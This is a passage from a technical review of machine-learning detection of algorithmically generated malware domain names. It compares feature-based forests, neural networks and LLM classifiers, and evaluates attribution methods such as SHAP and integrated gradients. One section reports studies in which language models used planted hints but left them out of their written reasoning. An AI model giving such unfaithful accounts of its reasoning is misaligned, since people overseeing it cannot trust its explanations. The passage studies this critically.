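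| | Ramnit | Hesperbot |
|---|---|---|
| Training names | 8,000 | 142 |
| Total divided by class size | 52.7 | 2,966 |
| Weight at γ = 0.3 | 3.28 | 11.0 |
| Weight × training names | about 26,300 | about 1,560 |

A mistake on a Hesperbot name therefore counts 3.4 times as much in training as a mistake on a Ramnit name. Ramnit as a whole still has about 17 times as much influence on training as Hesperbot, down from 56 times without weights. With full rebalancing (γ = 1), each of the four training names in the Dnsbenchmark family would count as much as 2,000 Ramnit names, so the network could overfit to those four.

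Weighting raised the average F1 of all three multiclass networks in the study, but M-ResNet still labelled many Hesperbot names as Ramnit.

### DRIFT, a 2026 design

DRIFT is a binary classifier with two branches, because random-looking names and names made of words need different units. The character branch uses single letters, digits, hyphens and dots. The subword branch uses a vocabulary of 30,522 fragments, so it can split company-depend into a few familiar pieces, while it splits mwkwhvkdpp into very short ones.

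Each branch is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each of its 12 layers gives every token (a character or fragment) a new list of numbers, which is a weighted mix of the lists for all the tokens in the name. The network calculates the weights from the lists themselves, so the first and last letters can influence each other directly. Transformers have no built-in way to track token order, so the program adds a second learned list to each token to represent its position.

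Before DRIFT learns which names are malicious, each branch trains on three tasks whose answers come from the names themselves, a step called self-supervised pre-training.

- In the first task, the program hides 15% of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the rest. In getadobeflashplayer, a hidden "y" is easy to guess, so the loss can be close to zero. In mwkwhvkdpp, the other letters give almost no clue, so the best guess is about 1 in 26 and the loss is about 3.3.
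- In the second, the program shuffles all the tokens, and the network predicts which token belongs in each position.
- In the third, the program shuffles half of the names, and the network decides whether each name is shuffled or intact.

The training program adds the three losses together. For a random name, the second and third tasks are nearly impossible, since a shuffled random string looks like any other random string. The network therefore uses these tasks mainly to learn the regularities of names that have some structure, which may be why the tasks help it tell those names from random ones.

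Supervised training, called fine-tuning, comes next. The program summarises each branch by taking the maximum and the mean of its final numbers over all tokens, then joins these summaries into a list of 1,024 numbers and passes it to a small classifier. It first trains only the classifier, keeping the branches frozen. It then unfreezes the branches and trains them with a learning rate 100 times smaller than the classifier's, so that training on the new labels does not erase what they learned in pre-training.

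Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter, using domain names from later years than the training data. F1 was 0.965 with both branches, 0.951 with the subword branch alone and 0.939 with the character branch alone. Keeping the branches frozen throughout training lowered F1 by only 0.6 percentage points. The choice of vocabulary made hardly any difference, and even a ready-made vocabulary for ordinary English did about as well as those built from domain names.

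The designs also differ in what they remove from a name beforehand. Woodbridge and colleagues dropped the top-level domain. Drichel and colleagues kept the full name in 2020 because their networks lost accuracy without the suffix and the extra labels. DRIFT drops the suffix and platform names such as ddns and blogspot, which appear mostly in one class. Keeping them would probably raise the benchmark score, but the network might use them as a shortcut.

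### Asking a language model

A large language model predicts the next token of a text and is trained on a wide range of writing, not specifically on domain names. There are two main ways to turn it into a classifier.

Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled domain names until the model reliably produces the right label. Changing billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so developers often freeze them and train small added matrices instead, a method called low-rank adaptation. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user writes an instruction asking for a label, either without examples (zero-shot) or with a few labelled ones (few-shot). *LLMs for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection* (2024) tested both fine-tuning and prompting with examples on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using names from 68 malware families. It found that fine-tuning on specialised data improved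 detection, while examples in the prompt let the model adapt to new threats without much retraining.

Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán (2025), in *The machines are watching*, prompted nine commercial models without fine-tuning. On a balanced set of 50,000 names, the best reached 89.3% accuracy and the worst 77.3%, and all of them produced many false positives. Telling the models which features of the name to consider barely helped. Asked to name the malware family from ten examples, the models were almost perfect on names derived from hash functions but struggled with names built from dictionary words. The models all date from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

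The choice of examples seems to matter more than the instruction. Menisov, Morgunov and Timashov (2026), in *An approach to contextual example mining for DGA domain identification using large language models*, prompted Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Their method picks labelled names that resemble the one being classified, but penalises examples that are too similar to one another. It then looks for the order that makes the model most certain of its answer. If the model gives "DGA" a probability of 0.9 and "Normal" 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and orders with lower uncertainty rank higher. F1 rose from 0.81 with a plain prompt to 0.94 with the full method.

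However, this ranking can also favour answers that are confident but wrong. The small Gemma model scored the same as DeepSeek, which is more than 150 times larger. This suggests that much of the performance comes from the retrieved examples. A simple vote among the most similar labelled names, with no language model, would test this, but the comparison does not include one.

Researchers are also prompting newer models to judge names that imitate brands, a different problem. *ClaimMirage* (2026) collected 622,080 judgments from five open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to study how claims inside a name change the verdict. Its prompt allows only a true-or-false flag for each name, so the verdicts come without reasons. A language model can write a reason if asked, but that text is another prediction and may not describe how the model reached its label.

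### What the networks appear to learn

Drichel and colleagues (2020) looked for clues in the multiclass networks' mistakes. They wrote a pattern for each family that covers all its known names. Ramnit's names, for example, have 8 to 19 letters from a to y, followed by bid, click, com or eu. The networks mislabelled many names from other families as Ramnit, which is unsurprising when the names fit its pattern. The names they never mislabelled this way were more revealing. If no name mislabelled as Ramnit contains a z, for instance, the network has probably learned that Ramnit does not use that letter.

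| Clue that a name is not from Ramnit | M-ResNet | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedep name contains a digit | Respected | Respected | Missed |
| Bedep name contains a z | Respected | Missed | Missed |
| Goznym name has fewer than 8 letters | Respected | Respected | Respected |
| Goznym name contains a z | Respected | Respected | Missed |

Similar comparisons suggested that the networks use a name's length and suffix. Feodo's names have 16 or 18 letters and Blackhole's always have 16, and no 18-letter Feodo name was classified as Blackhole. The networks had apparently learned some of the features that people design by hand. However, the evidence is indirect, and it is limited for Goznym, which had only 291 training names.

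Drichel and colleagues then removed all these clues. They took one DGA whose names consist of ten letters followed by .com, and altered another to produce names of the same form. They generated 350,000 names with each and trained the binary classifiers to tell the two sets apart, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FANCI | 50.2% |
| Convolutional network | 51.6% |
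| LSTM | 58.4% |
| B-ResNet | 69.9% |

B-ResNet must have found something that the patterns do not capture, possibly a trace of the number generator. For example, a hypothetical generator could use the formula X<sub>n+1</sub> = (5·X<sub>n</sub> + 3) mod 64 and turn each number into a letter by its remainder after division by 26. Starting from 5, the numbers are 5, 28, 15, 14 and 9, and the letters are f, c, p, o and j. Odd and even numbers always alternate, so the letters alternate between two halves of the alphabet (b, d, f… and a, c, e…). A random ten-letter name has a 1 in 512 chance of doing this. A filter covering two characters could detect the pattern, but the vowel ratio and the length would not reveal it.

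Real generators leave subtler traces, if any. The experiment does not establish what B-ResNet used, and a slight difference in letter frequencies could also have contributed. FANCI's failure is weak evidence about feature-based classifiers in general, because its features were not designed to separate one DGA from another.

Woodbridge and colleagues concluded that their LSTM had learned the dictionary of Suppobox, a malware family that makes domain names by joining English words. The LSTM caught 32% of Suppobox's names, while the random forest with hand-made features caught none. Their conclusion is plausible, since the same words recur in the training names, and the LSTM caught nothing from Matsnu, another word-based family that had about a twentieth as much training data. But they inferred it from the detection rates and did not find the dictionary inside the network.

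The researchers looked inside the network by colouring each character of a name according to the value of one memory cell. One cell roughly tracked the length of the name and partly reset at dots and hyphens. Another built up over random strings, and a third over hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). They could not work out what the value represented for most cells.

The networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size. The LSTM has about 137,000 weights, going by its layer sizes, and M-ResNet has about 3.2 million. But even a small network would be hard to interpret, because its individual numbers need not mean anything on their own. In the LSTM, someone could mix the 128 columns of the embedding table together and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. Nearly every number in the table would change, but every domain name would get exactly the same score. A single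 column therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a feature such as the vowel ratio.

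## How is a verdict traced to its causes, and how far can the trace be trusted?

Nobody can read hundreds of deep trees or three million weights, so researchers use a second program to estimate which parts of a domain name led to a verdict. Its output, an attribution, is a number for each feature or character, positive if that feature or character raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

An attribution explains one verdict. Drichel and colleagues chose EXPLAIN's features using global importance scores, which measure how much a feature matters over a whole set of names. A feature's global importance can differ a lot from its effect on one verdict. For example, the hyphen count matters little overall but is probably the main reason to assign a particular name to Redyms.

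Global scores can also mislead about the forest as a whole. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that a feature's mean decrease in impurity can fall when the feature becomes more important. In their first tree, a patient's risk score is 80 with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The second tree adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more. Yet if equal numbers of patients reach every leaf, cough's decrease in impurity (here, variance) drops from 800 to 625. This happens because the first tree splits on cough last and the second splits on it first, and in these trees the last split gets more of the credit.

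### Sharing out a score

Suppose a single decision tree has learned from 800 domain names, 80 of them malicious. It first tests whether the longest run of consonants exceeds four letters, then whether the vowel ratio is below 0.25.

| Run of consonants above four? | Vowel ratio below 0.25? | Training names | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 0.10 |
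| No | No | 500 | 0 |

The Conficker name mwkwhvkdpp.info has ten consonants in a row and no vowels, so it lands in the first leaf and scores 0.90. The average score over all 800 names is 0.10. An attribution has to split this 0.80 difference across the two features.

One way to trace a verdict is to reveal the features one at a time and watch how the expected score changes. With only the run of consonants, the name could be in either of the first two leaves, and the expected score is 0.60. With only the vowel ratio, the expected score is 0.20, and with both features it is 0.90. The credit each feature gets depends on which is revealed first.

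| Order | Credit to consonants | Credit to vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants first | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Vowels first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The averages are Shapley values, and they add up to 0.80. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. SHAP, the attribution method named after them, treats features as the players and the classifier's score as the winnings. The general formula for feature i is:

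φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when the program has only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always ½.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never changes the result gets none, and a player's credit in two games combined is the sum of that player's credits in each. The rule also seems to match intuition. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide 60 points of risk between fever and cough in the study's first tree, the most common answer was an even split, as the Shapley rule gives.

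If the attacker broke up the run of consonants, the score in this tree would fall by 0.80, because a name with few vowels and no long run lands in the third leaf. The credit of 0.60 is easy to misread as the size of that fall, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that published papers make this mistake.

### What TreeSHAP does with a forest

The formula needs an expected score for every set of features, and EXPLAIN's 76 features have 2<sup>76</sup> sets, or about 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. TreeSHAP, the algorithm from Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through the sets one by one.

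For any one set of features, the calculation sends the name down the tree, following the name's answer at each question about a feature in the set. At any other question, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training names that took it. If the set contains only the vowel ratio, the example tree's first question can't be answered. One eighth of the training names went to the "yes" side and seven eighths to the "no" side. The vowel ratio then leads to 0.90 on the "yes" side and 0.10 on the "no" side, so the expected score is 0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.20.

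TreeSHAP avoids repeating this for each set by going through the tree once and tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each node. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. The work then grows with the square of the tree's depth, which is 1,849 for a tree 43 levels deep, instead of doubling with every extra feature. A feature's credit in a forest is the average of its credits in the trees. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one verdict from 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, over 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

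EXPLAIN's best version has a forest for each family, so TreeSHAP could explain the score of the forest whose family was chosen. But little direct evidence supports this use. Drichel and Meyer found only a few studies of explanation in DGA detection, and only one relied mainly on SHAP. Its classifier used records of DNS traffic.

### When features overlap

An expected score of 0.26 is as defensible as 0.20, because it is the average score of the 250 training names with a low vowel ratio, 50 of which are in the first leaf and 200 in the third. TreeSHAP's weighting at the first question does not account for the fact that names with few vowels are more likely to have long runs of consonants.

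Conditional SHAP averages over names that share the known values, which gives 0.26. Interventional SHAP, which TreeSHAP can also calculate, keeps the known values and fills in the missing ones from randomly chosen background names, even if the combination makes no sense. With all 800 training names as the background, the same verdict has three explanations.

| Version | Score with consonants only | Score with vowels only | Credit to consonants | Credit to vowels |
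|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP's default weighting | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The differences are small because the two features overlap only loosely, but they can be much larger. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that this makes SHAP unsafe as the only explanation of a malware verdict, and they prove that both versions of SHAP go wrong when features depend on one another.

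Conditional SHAP splits credit among features that carry exactly the same information, even if the model uses only one of them. It averages over the orders in which features can be revealed. If there are m such features, whichever comes first gets all the credit because it reveals the rest. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. For example, EXPLAIN has three overlapping length features, which all equal 10 for mwkwhvkdpp.info. If the forest used only one of them and length raised the score by 0.30, each would get about 0.10, and length could then rank below a weaker reason.

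An unused feature can also get credit when the overlap is only partial. With two features, conditional SHAP gives the unused one half the difference between the average score of names that share its value and the average score of all names. For example, a classifier might use only the run of consonants and give an average score of 0.10 on each of two networks. If names with a hyphen average 0.30 on the first network, the hyphen gets +0.10. If hyphenated names on the second network are mostly harmless typing errors that average 0.04, the same hyphen in the same name gets −0.03.

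Interventional SHAP gives no credit to a feature the forest doesn't use, but it makes the forest score impossible names. For example, it can combine the Conficker name's run of ten consonants with the length of a six-character name. The training data contained nothing like that, so the forest's score for it means little.

Mohseni and colleagues ran their experiments on Windows programs, not domain names. They used two popular tools, LightGBM and XGBoost, which build trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features, the originals' credit fell by 49.5% with LightGBM, against a predicted 50%, and accuracy did not change. Across tests with up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6% with LightGBM and 37.9% with XGBoost. XGBoost's results were much more erratic, with some groups of features losing over 80% of their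 credit and others briefly gaining.

If the experiment used TreeSHAP, the usual tool for such models, its close match with the prediction supports the claim about dilution but not the claim about unused features. TreeSHAP gives no credit to a feature that no tree uses, so the copies would have gained credit only because the trees had split on some of them. Sharing credit among features that the model uses interchangeably is reasonable. Dilution probably affects EXPLAIN too, because its random draws of features will often make one length feature stand in for another.

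The ranking of overlapping features is also unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained XGBoost on simulated data with different random seeds. When features within a group had a correlation of 0.9, two of them swapped ranks in 48% of model pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Features from different groups swapped in fewer than 2%. Ranking length above vowel ratio may therefore be fairly stable, but ranking one length feature above another is not.

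### Grouping, and stating the comparison

The simplest fix is to give a whole group of features a single credit. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features and recommends this when developers have built many features from a few sources. The three length features would become one reason with a credit of 0.30. Grouping can also reveal a reason that a short list would omit. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) notes that several related features can each miss the top ten even though their combined credit belongs there. EXPLAIN's 64-feature version already solves part of the problem by dropping near-duplicates.

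Another option is to average the credits from many separately trained models, though this takes a lot of computation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging 25 models brought the swaps on simulated data below 1%. On a real breast cancer data set, 25 models still left 30%, and it took 50 to remove them. Building a larger single model does not help, according to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026). These results come from boosted trees, and a random forest may be more stable because its trees do not depend on one another.

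Grouping still leaves a choice between the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends the interventional version for a loan applicant who wants to know what raised the model's score, and the conditional version for a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a disease. An analyst who asks why the classifier flagged a name has the same kind of question as the applicant, so the interventional version fits better. Sarpong and Commey also recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tables of features.

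The credits also depend on the choice of background names. If the background is a balanced training set, half of it malicious, the credits explain why a name is more suspicious than a mixture that no real network contains. An analyst is more likely to want to know why the name stands out in their own office, and using last month's harmless failed lookups from that office as the background comes closer to explaining this. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the background data, the grouping, the version of SHAP and the weaknesses likely to apply. Their example for a credit-risk model is one paragraph long, so following the checklist takes little work.

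These replies answer most of the objection, but not Mohseni and colleagues' broader point that SHAP explains a model's score rather than the malware. A correct attribution can show that a forest relied on a pattern unrelated to malware.

### Tracing a verdict through a network

A neural classifier has no named features, so an explanation attributes its score to the characters of the domain name. The simplest method calculates the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each input number changes slightly. A list of numbers represents each character, so the method then combines their gradients into one value per character.

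A gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters a lot. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup>. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.993, but the curve has levelled off by x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034.

Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline, x′, such as a name made entirely of padding. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

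φ<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, this gives the full 0.993. The credits always add up to the difference between the name's score and the baseline's score, much as in SHAP. They also depend on the baseline. If the score is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to the second. The steps between the baseline and the name aren't real names, since no character lies halfway between padding and w.

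Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule: share of the total | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| z<sup>+</sup>: positive contributions only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| α2β1: positive shares doubled, minus negative shares | 1.60 | 0.40 | −1.00 |

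Every row adds up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed back to the characters. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses the z<sup>+</sup> rule in most layers.

The z<sup>+</sup> rule produces tidy heatmaps that barely reflect the network's last layers, which decide the verdict. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that multiplying many matrices without negative entries gradually wipes out the influence of the later ones. The z<sup>+</sup> rule multiplies such a chain, and its later matrices belong to the last layers. On an image network, the z<sup>+</sup> heatmap explaining "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one explaining "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. Deep Taylor and α2β1 had the same problem, but gradients and integrated gradients do not.

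The evidence on LRP is mixed. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) cites earlier studies in which LRP gave faithful results for a network's intermediate layers. M-ResNet reads text through narrow filters, which may slow the loss of information, but it also has more than 20 convolutional layers. An easy check would be to see whether a name's heatmap for the family the network chose differs from its heatmap for the runner-up.

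B-cos instead changes the network itself. Böhle and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a replacement for the ordinary weighted sum. Its output depends on the angle between the input and the weights, and shrinks sharply when the two point in different directions. If the input has length 1 and the cosine of the angle is squared, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input. During training, this aligns the weights with the patterns that matter for the task, which makes them easier to interpret.

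### Twenty methods on domain names

Drichel and Meyer compared 20 methods, 12 of them versions of LRP. They trained four copies of M-ResNet on different parts of their data and explained the verdicts on about 1.2 million names that none of the copies had been trained on.

The fidelity test removes the most relevant character of a name, then the two most relevant, and so on up to ten. If the explanation is good, the network's score for its original verdict drops quickly, so a lower result is better. One version of the test deletes the characters and the other replaces them with padding. Sparsity is higher when an explanation concentrates on a few characters. Stability is the average variation in a character's relevance among the four networks, so lower is better.

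| Method | Fidelity, deleting | Fidelity, replacing | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 | 0.259 | 0.751 | 0.182 | 0.0092 |
| B-cos | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.173 | 0.0099 |
| Deep Taylor | 0.131 | 0.303 | 0.663 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| LRP z<sup>+</sup> | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.599 | 0.104 | 0.0006 |
| LRP α2β1 | 0.198 | 0.392 | 0.791 | 0.227 | 0.0009 |
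| Plain gradient | 0.165 | 0.285 | 0.690 | 0.282 | 0.0002 |

Integrated gradients had the best fidelity when characters were missing, and B-cos had the best fidelity when padding replaced them. Deep Taylor was the most stable method, and α2β1 was the sparsest. All 20 methods were fast enough for an analyst's work.

α2β1 shows why sparsity alone is a poor guide. It sometimes highlighted only characters that counted against a verdict about which the network was very confident. Drichel and Meyer dropped B-cos because it made the classifier slightly less accurate and its explanations were not much different from the others. They recommended deep Taylor, integrated gradients and z<sup>+</sup>, and noted that integrated gradients gives the sparsest explanations of the three.

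The fidelity scores are better for comparing methods than for judging whether any of them is good. Deleting ten characters from mwkwhvkdpp.info leaves only five, so almost any explanation would make the score collapse. A score for deleting characters at random would show how much better than chance 0.128 is, but the comparison lacks one. Deleting characters also changes the name's length and can leave padding in the middle, which never occurred in training. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of important characters.

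Deep Taylor and z<sup>+</sup> may look stable for either of two reasons. Drichel and Meyer suggest that the four networks learned the same predictive features. But Sixt and colleagues found that later layers hardly affect the heatmaps of some methods, including these two, and a heatmap that ignores much of the network may vary less from one network to the next. Neither study tests this second explanation on domain names. On the present evidence, integrated gradients is the safest choice of the three, since it does not share this insensitivity to later layers.

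Reading heatmaps one by one would take too long, so Drichel and Meyer grouped them for each method and class using DBSCAN, an algorithm that puts explanations together if they have enough close neighbours. They then reviewed the groups by hand, with green marking characters that supported the verdict and red marking those that opposed it. A group in which the same position is always green suggests that the network has learned a rule. They found the missing hyphen feature this way, along with several shortcuts, such as the weight the networks gave to a leading "www.".

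### A list of features or a coloured name

For mwkwhvkdpp.info, the invented decision tree would rank a run of ten consonants (+0.60) above a vowel ratio of 0 (+0.20). M-ResNet would show the name with some characters in darker green than others.

A person can check the reasons in the list of features, provided that the features have a plain meaning. The list can also include the absence of something. The most suspicious thing about this domain name is that it has no vowels, but a heatmap can only colour the letters that are present.

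A heatmap is more useful than a feature list when location within the name matters. In egtadobeflashplayer.net, it could mark the scrambled letters at the start, while a list could only show that some overall measure was slightly unusual. But the reader of a heatmap has to work out why the marked characters matter, whereas a list names the feature. Drichel and Meyer often saw dots in green and reasoned that the network was using them to infer the length of the name and the number of its parts. They had to generate new names of different lengths to check this.

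Sarpong and Commey point out that credits for features and characters are not directly comparable, so the numbers alone don't show which explanation is better. The 20-method test covered only neural networks. In 2021, Drichel and colleagues called for a direct comparison with their feature-based classifier and described EXPLAIN as a necessary first step towards it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. It did not show that they always fail. It also found that, for a specific question, running the model again on changed inputs can work better. This simpler test would work on both feature-based classifiers and deep learning models.

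Because domain names are short, a classifier can score every one-character variant almost instantly. There are about 360 for mwkwhvkdpp. Single changes aren't always enough, though. In the example tree, none of the 360 would lower the score, because replacing one letter in a run of ten consonants always leaves at least five in a row. Two well-placed vowels would lower it to 0.10. Unlike an attribution, such a test shows exactly which changes would alter the verdict.

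### Can a language model explain its own verdict?

A language model can write its reasons in plain English, which neither SHAP nor a heatmap does. If it flags mwkwhvkdpp.info and writes that the name has no vowels, the reason is true and sensible. But the model may have flagged the name because it was on a published list of Conficker domains in its training data, and produced the reason afterwards. The rationale is faithful only if it reflects what determined the verdict.

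There are good grounds to doubt that a language model's explanation shows how it reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions. Models, including more recent ones designed to reason step by step, often used a hint to reach their answer but left it out of their written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the model's verdict. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models, which makes the negative results less certain too.

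*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's rationales help other models predict its behaviour. They raised prediction accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Most of the errors remained, so an analyst could use such a rationale as a lead but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model reached its verdict.

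Some researchers avoid the problem by calculating an attribution first and then putting it into words. The wording can still be wrong, but the reasons come from a measurement of the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these explanations with the model's own rationales in question answering.

Another approach is to ask the model for a reason that someone can test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own verdict would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. This check would take seconds for a domain name. If a model attributes a malicious verdict to missing vowels, it should be able to add some and then classify the new name as benign. The study also found that prompting models with a rationale made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose,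 but less likely to change the verdict.

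## Which is more accurate on the same data?

When both kinds of classifier train and test on the same domain names, the best neural one is slightly more accurate than the best feature-based one. It leads by about two points of macro-averaged F1 when identifying which malware family generated a name, and by about 0.15 points of accuracy when separating malicious names from benign ones. Few studies compare the two fairly, because most researchers test their own classifier against a weak version of the other kind or against scores that other people got on different data.

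### One test with 91 classes

The best comparison for identifying a domain's DGA family comes from the 2021 study that introduced EXPLAIN. Drichel and colleagues ran the comparison on the half of their data that they had not used for feature selection. This half held about 500,000 domain names from 90 DGA families and the university's failed lookups of September 2019, with at most 10,000 from each class.

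Drichel and colleagues tested every classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They split the domain names into five equal parts, each with the same mix of families, then trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure five times, so each score below is an average over 25 trained models.

Drichel and colleagues compared EXPLAIN with the LSTM, the convolutional network and the residual network M-ResNet, each with and without extra weight on errors in rare families. They also compared it with FANCI, a feature-based classifier. FANCI was built for the binary task, so they tried five ways of adapting it to 91 classes.

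| Classifier | Kind | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-ResNet, weighted | Neural | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| M-ResNet | Neural | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| EXPLAIN, 76 features, one forest per family | Feature-based | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.780 |
| Convolutional network, weighted | Neural | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.780 |
| EXPLAIN, 64 features, one forest per family | Feature-based | 0.780 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
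| EXPLAIN, 28 features, one forest per family | Feature-based | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| EXPLAIN, 28 features, single forest | Feature-based | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.760 |
| Convolutional network | Neural | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.746 |
| LSTM, weighted | Neural | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.754 |
| LSTM | Neural | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.743 |
| FANCI, best of five versions | Feature-based | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.581 |

The best version of EXPLAIN is 1.8 points behind the best M-ResNet, but even the 28-feature versions beat both LSTMs and the unweighted convolutional network. M-ResNet's lead is entirely in recall. Averaged over the classes, EXPLAIN has about the same precision but finds fewer of each family's domain names.

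Scores differ more within each kind of classifier than between the best of each kind. Giving the rare families more weight raised the convolutional network's score by 2.6 points, and replacing FANCI's features with EXPLAIN's raised the feature-based score by 21 points. Comparing only FANCI with M-ResNet would have shown deep learning ahead by 23 points.

EXPLAIN had some advantages in this test. Its designers had studied other domain names from the same families and tuned its forests, while the networks mostly kept their published settings. But the same research group had designed M-ResNet a year earlier, also using names from DGArchive. Ulrike Meyer co-wrote the papers on FANCI, M-ResNet and EXPLAIN, so the group had less reason than most to weaken any of the three.

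Half-point differences between neighbouring rows in the table mean little, because the scores have no error margins and some classes are tiny. The rules allowed classes with only five names, which leaves one name in each test part. Whether a model classifies that name correctly can move the class's F1 between 0 and 1, which shifts the average over 91 classes by up to 1.1 points. Averaging over 25 models reduces this noise but does not remove it.

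### A few families account for the gap

M-ResNet and EXPLAIN did about equally well on most families and on the benign class. Both almost completely missed Dircrypt, Goznym, Hesperbot and Tempedreve.

Most of these failures happen because the families generate similar names. In the patterns that Drichel and colleagues wrote in 2020, three of these families overlap with Ramnit. Dircrypt generates names of 8 to 20 letters, Goznym 5 to 12, and Hesperbot 8 to 24, all followed by .com. Ramnit also uses .com for 88% of its names. A ten-letter .com name without a z could therefore come from any of the four.

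Letter frequencies don't help much either. *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (Casino, Lykousas and colleagues, 2020) lists Ramnit, Dircrypt, Hesperbot and Tempedreve among the generators that use their letters about equally often. A classifier that cannot tell such families apart does best by guessing the most common one, which in the 2020 training data was Ramnit by a wide margin.

Both classifiers also tended to confuse related families, such as Pykspa with Pykspa2 and Vidro with Vidrotid. These errors probably matter less to an analyst, since related malware is likely to need similar treatment.

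Only M-ResNet detected Redyms, Tempedrevetdd and Xshellghost. The study does not report their individual scores, but three of 91 families can contribute up to 3.3 points to macro-averaged F1. If M-ResNet's average F1 on them was 0.55 and EXPLAIN's was zero, they would account for the entire 1.8-point gap.

One network's lead over another can be just as concentrated in a few families. In 2020, the weighted M-ResNet beat the weighted LSTM by 5.3 points over 89 classes. On the seven families where they differed most, M-ResNet averaged 0.80 and the LSTM 0.20. Those seven families account for 4.8 of the 5.3 points and had an average of only 40 training names each. M-ResNet's main strength in that test was therefore learning families from very few examples.

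Drichel and colleagues took the overlap between EXPLAIN's and M-ResNet's results as a sign that the network learns features similar to the hand-made ones. This is weak evidence, because no classifier can separate families with indistinguishable domain names, whatever features it uses, and almost all classifiers easily recognize families with distinctive ones.

### Telling malicious names from benign ones

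The 2020 study compared FANCI with three networks on the binary task. The researchers built 20 data sets of 92,102 names each. Half the names in each set were benign failed lookups recorded at the university in May and June 2017, and the other half came in equal shares from the malware families that FANCI's designers had used. The researchers again ran five-fold cross-validation five times on each set.

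Earlier comparisons often pitted deep learning against a feature-based classifier built with little effort, and some cut off parts of the domain names that the classifier's features needed. To correct this, this study gave every classifier the full name, and FANCI reached about the accuracy its designers had published.

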